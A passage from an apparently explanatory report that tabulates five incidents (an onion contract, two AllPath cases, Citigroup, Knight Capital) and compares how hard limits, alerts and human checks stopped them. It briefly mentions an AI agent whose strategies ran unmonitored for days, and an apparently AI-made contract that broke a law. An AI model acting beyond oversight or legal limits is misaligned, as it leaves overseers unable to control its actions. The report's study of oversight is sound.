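The table compares the incidents by what ended them. The options audit isn't included because it didn't study any losses.

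| Incident | Stopped by a hard limit or automatic control | Effect of alerts | Stopped by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion contract | Nothing | No alert | Colleague who knew the law, before the deal |
| AllPath, rejected changes | Nothing | Request for approval led to a decision | Operator, before the change |
| AllPath, unmonitored strategies | Nothing | No alert | Operator, after days |
| Citigroup | $418 billion of $444 billion | Trader overrode the warnings, and monitoring staff didn't pass on alerts | Trader, after 14 minutes |
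| Knight Capital | Nothing | Nobody acted on 97 emails | Staff, after 45 minutes |

Automatic controls prevented by far the largest amount, and at Citigroup they did so within minutes, without anyone understanding what had gone wrong. But the limits on single stocks let through a total that no one would have approved, and a limit on amounts would not have stopped the onion contract.

Alerts look ineffective in both trading cases, but regulators investigate when warnings fail, not when a trader reads one and corrects a typing error. The two rejected changes in AllPath show that a request for approval can work. Zhang received six such requests in two and a half weeks, each for a single change and with the agent's reasons. The Citigroup trader received 711 lines of warnings at once, about an order they had just entered and believed to be correct.

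In three of the five incidents, someone stopped the problem without being prompted by an alert. The Citigroup trader was checking a colleague's work, Zhang was looking through the system, and Anthropic's employee was reading a chat. Each had information that the failed control didn't use: a separate risk system, the actual status of a strategy, or knowledge of a law. A firm can rely less on luck by scheduling such checks. For example, the kitchen firm's finance manager could read the bank's own statement every Friday, including the payments too small to trigger an alert.
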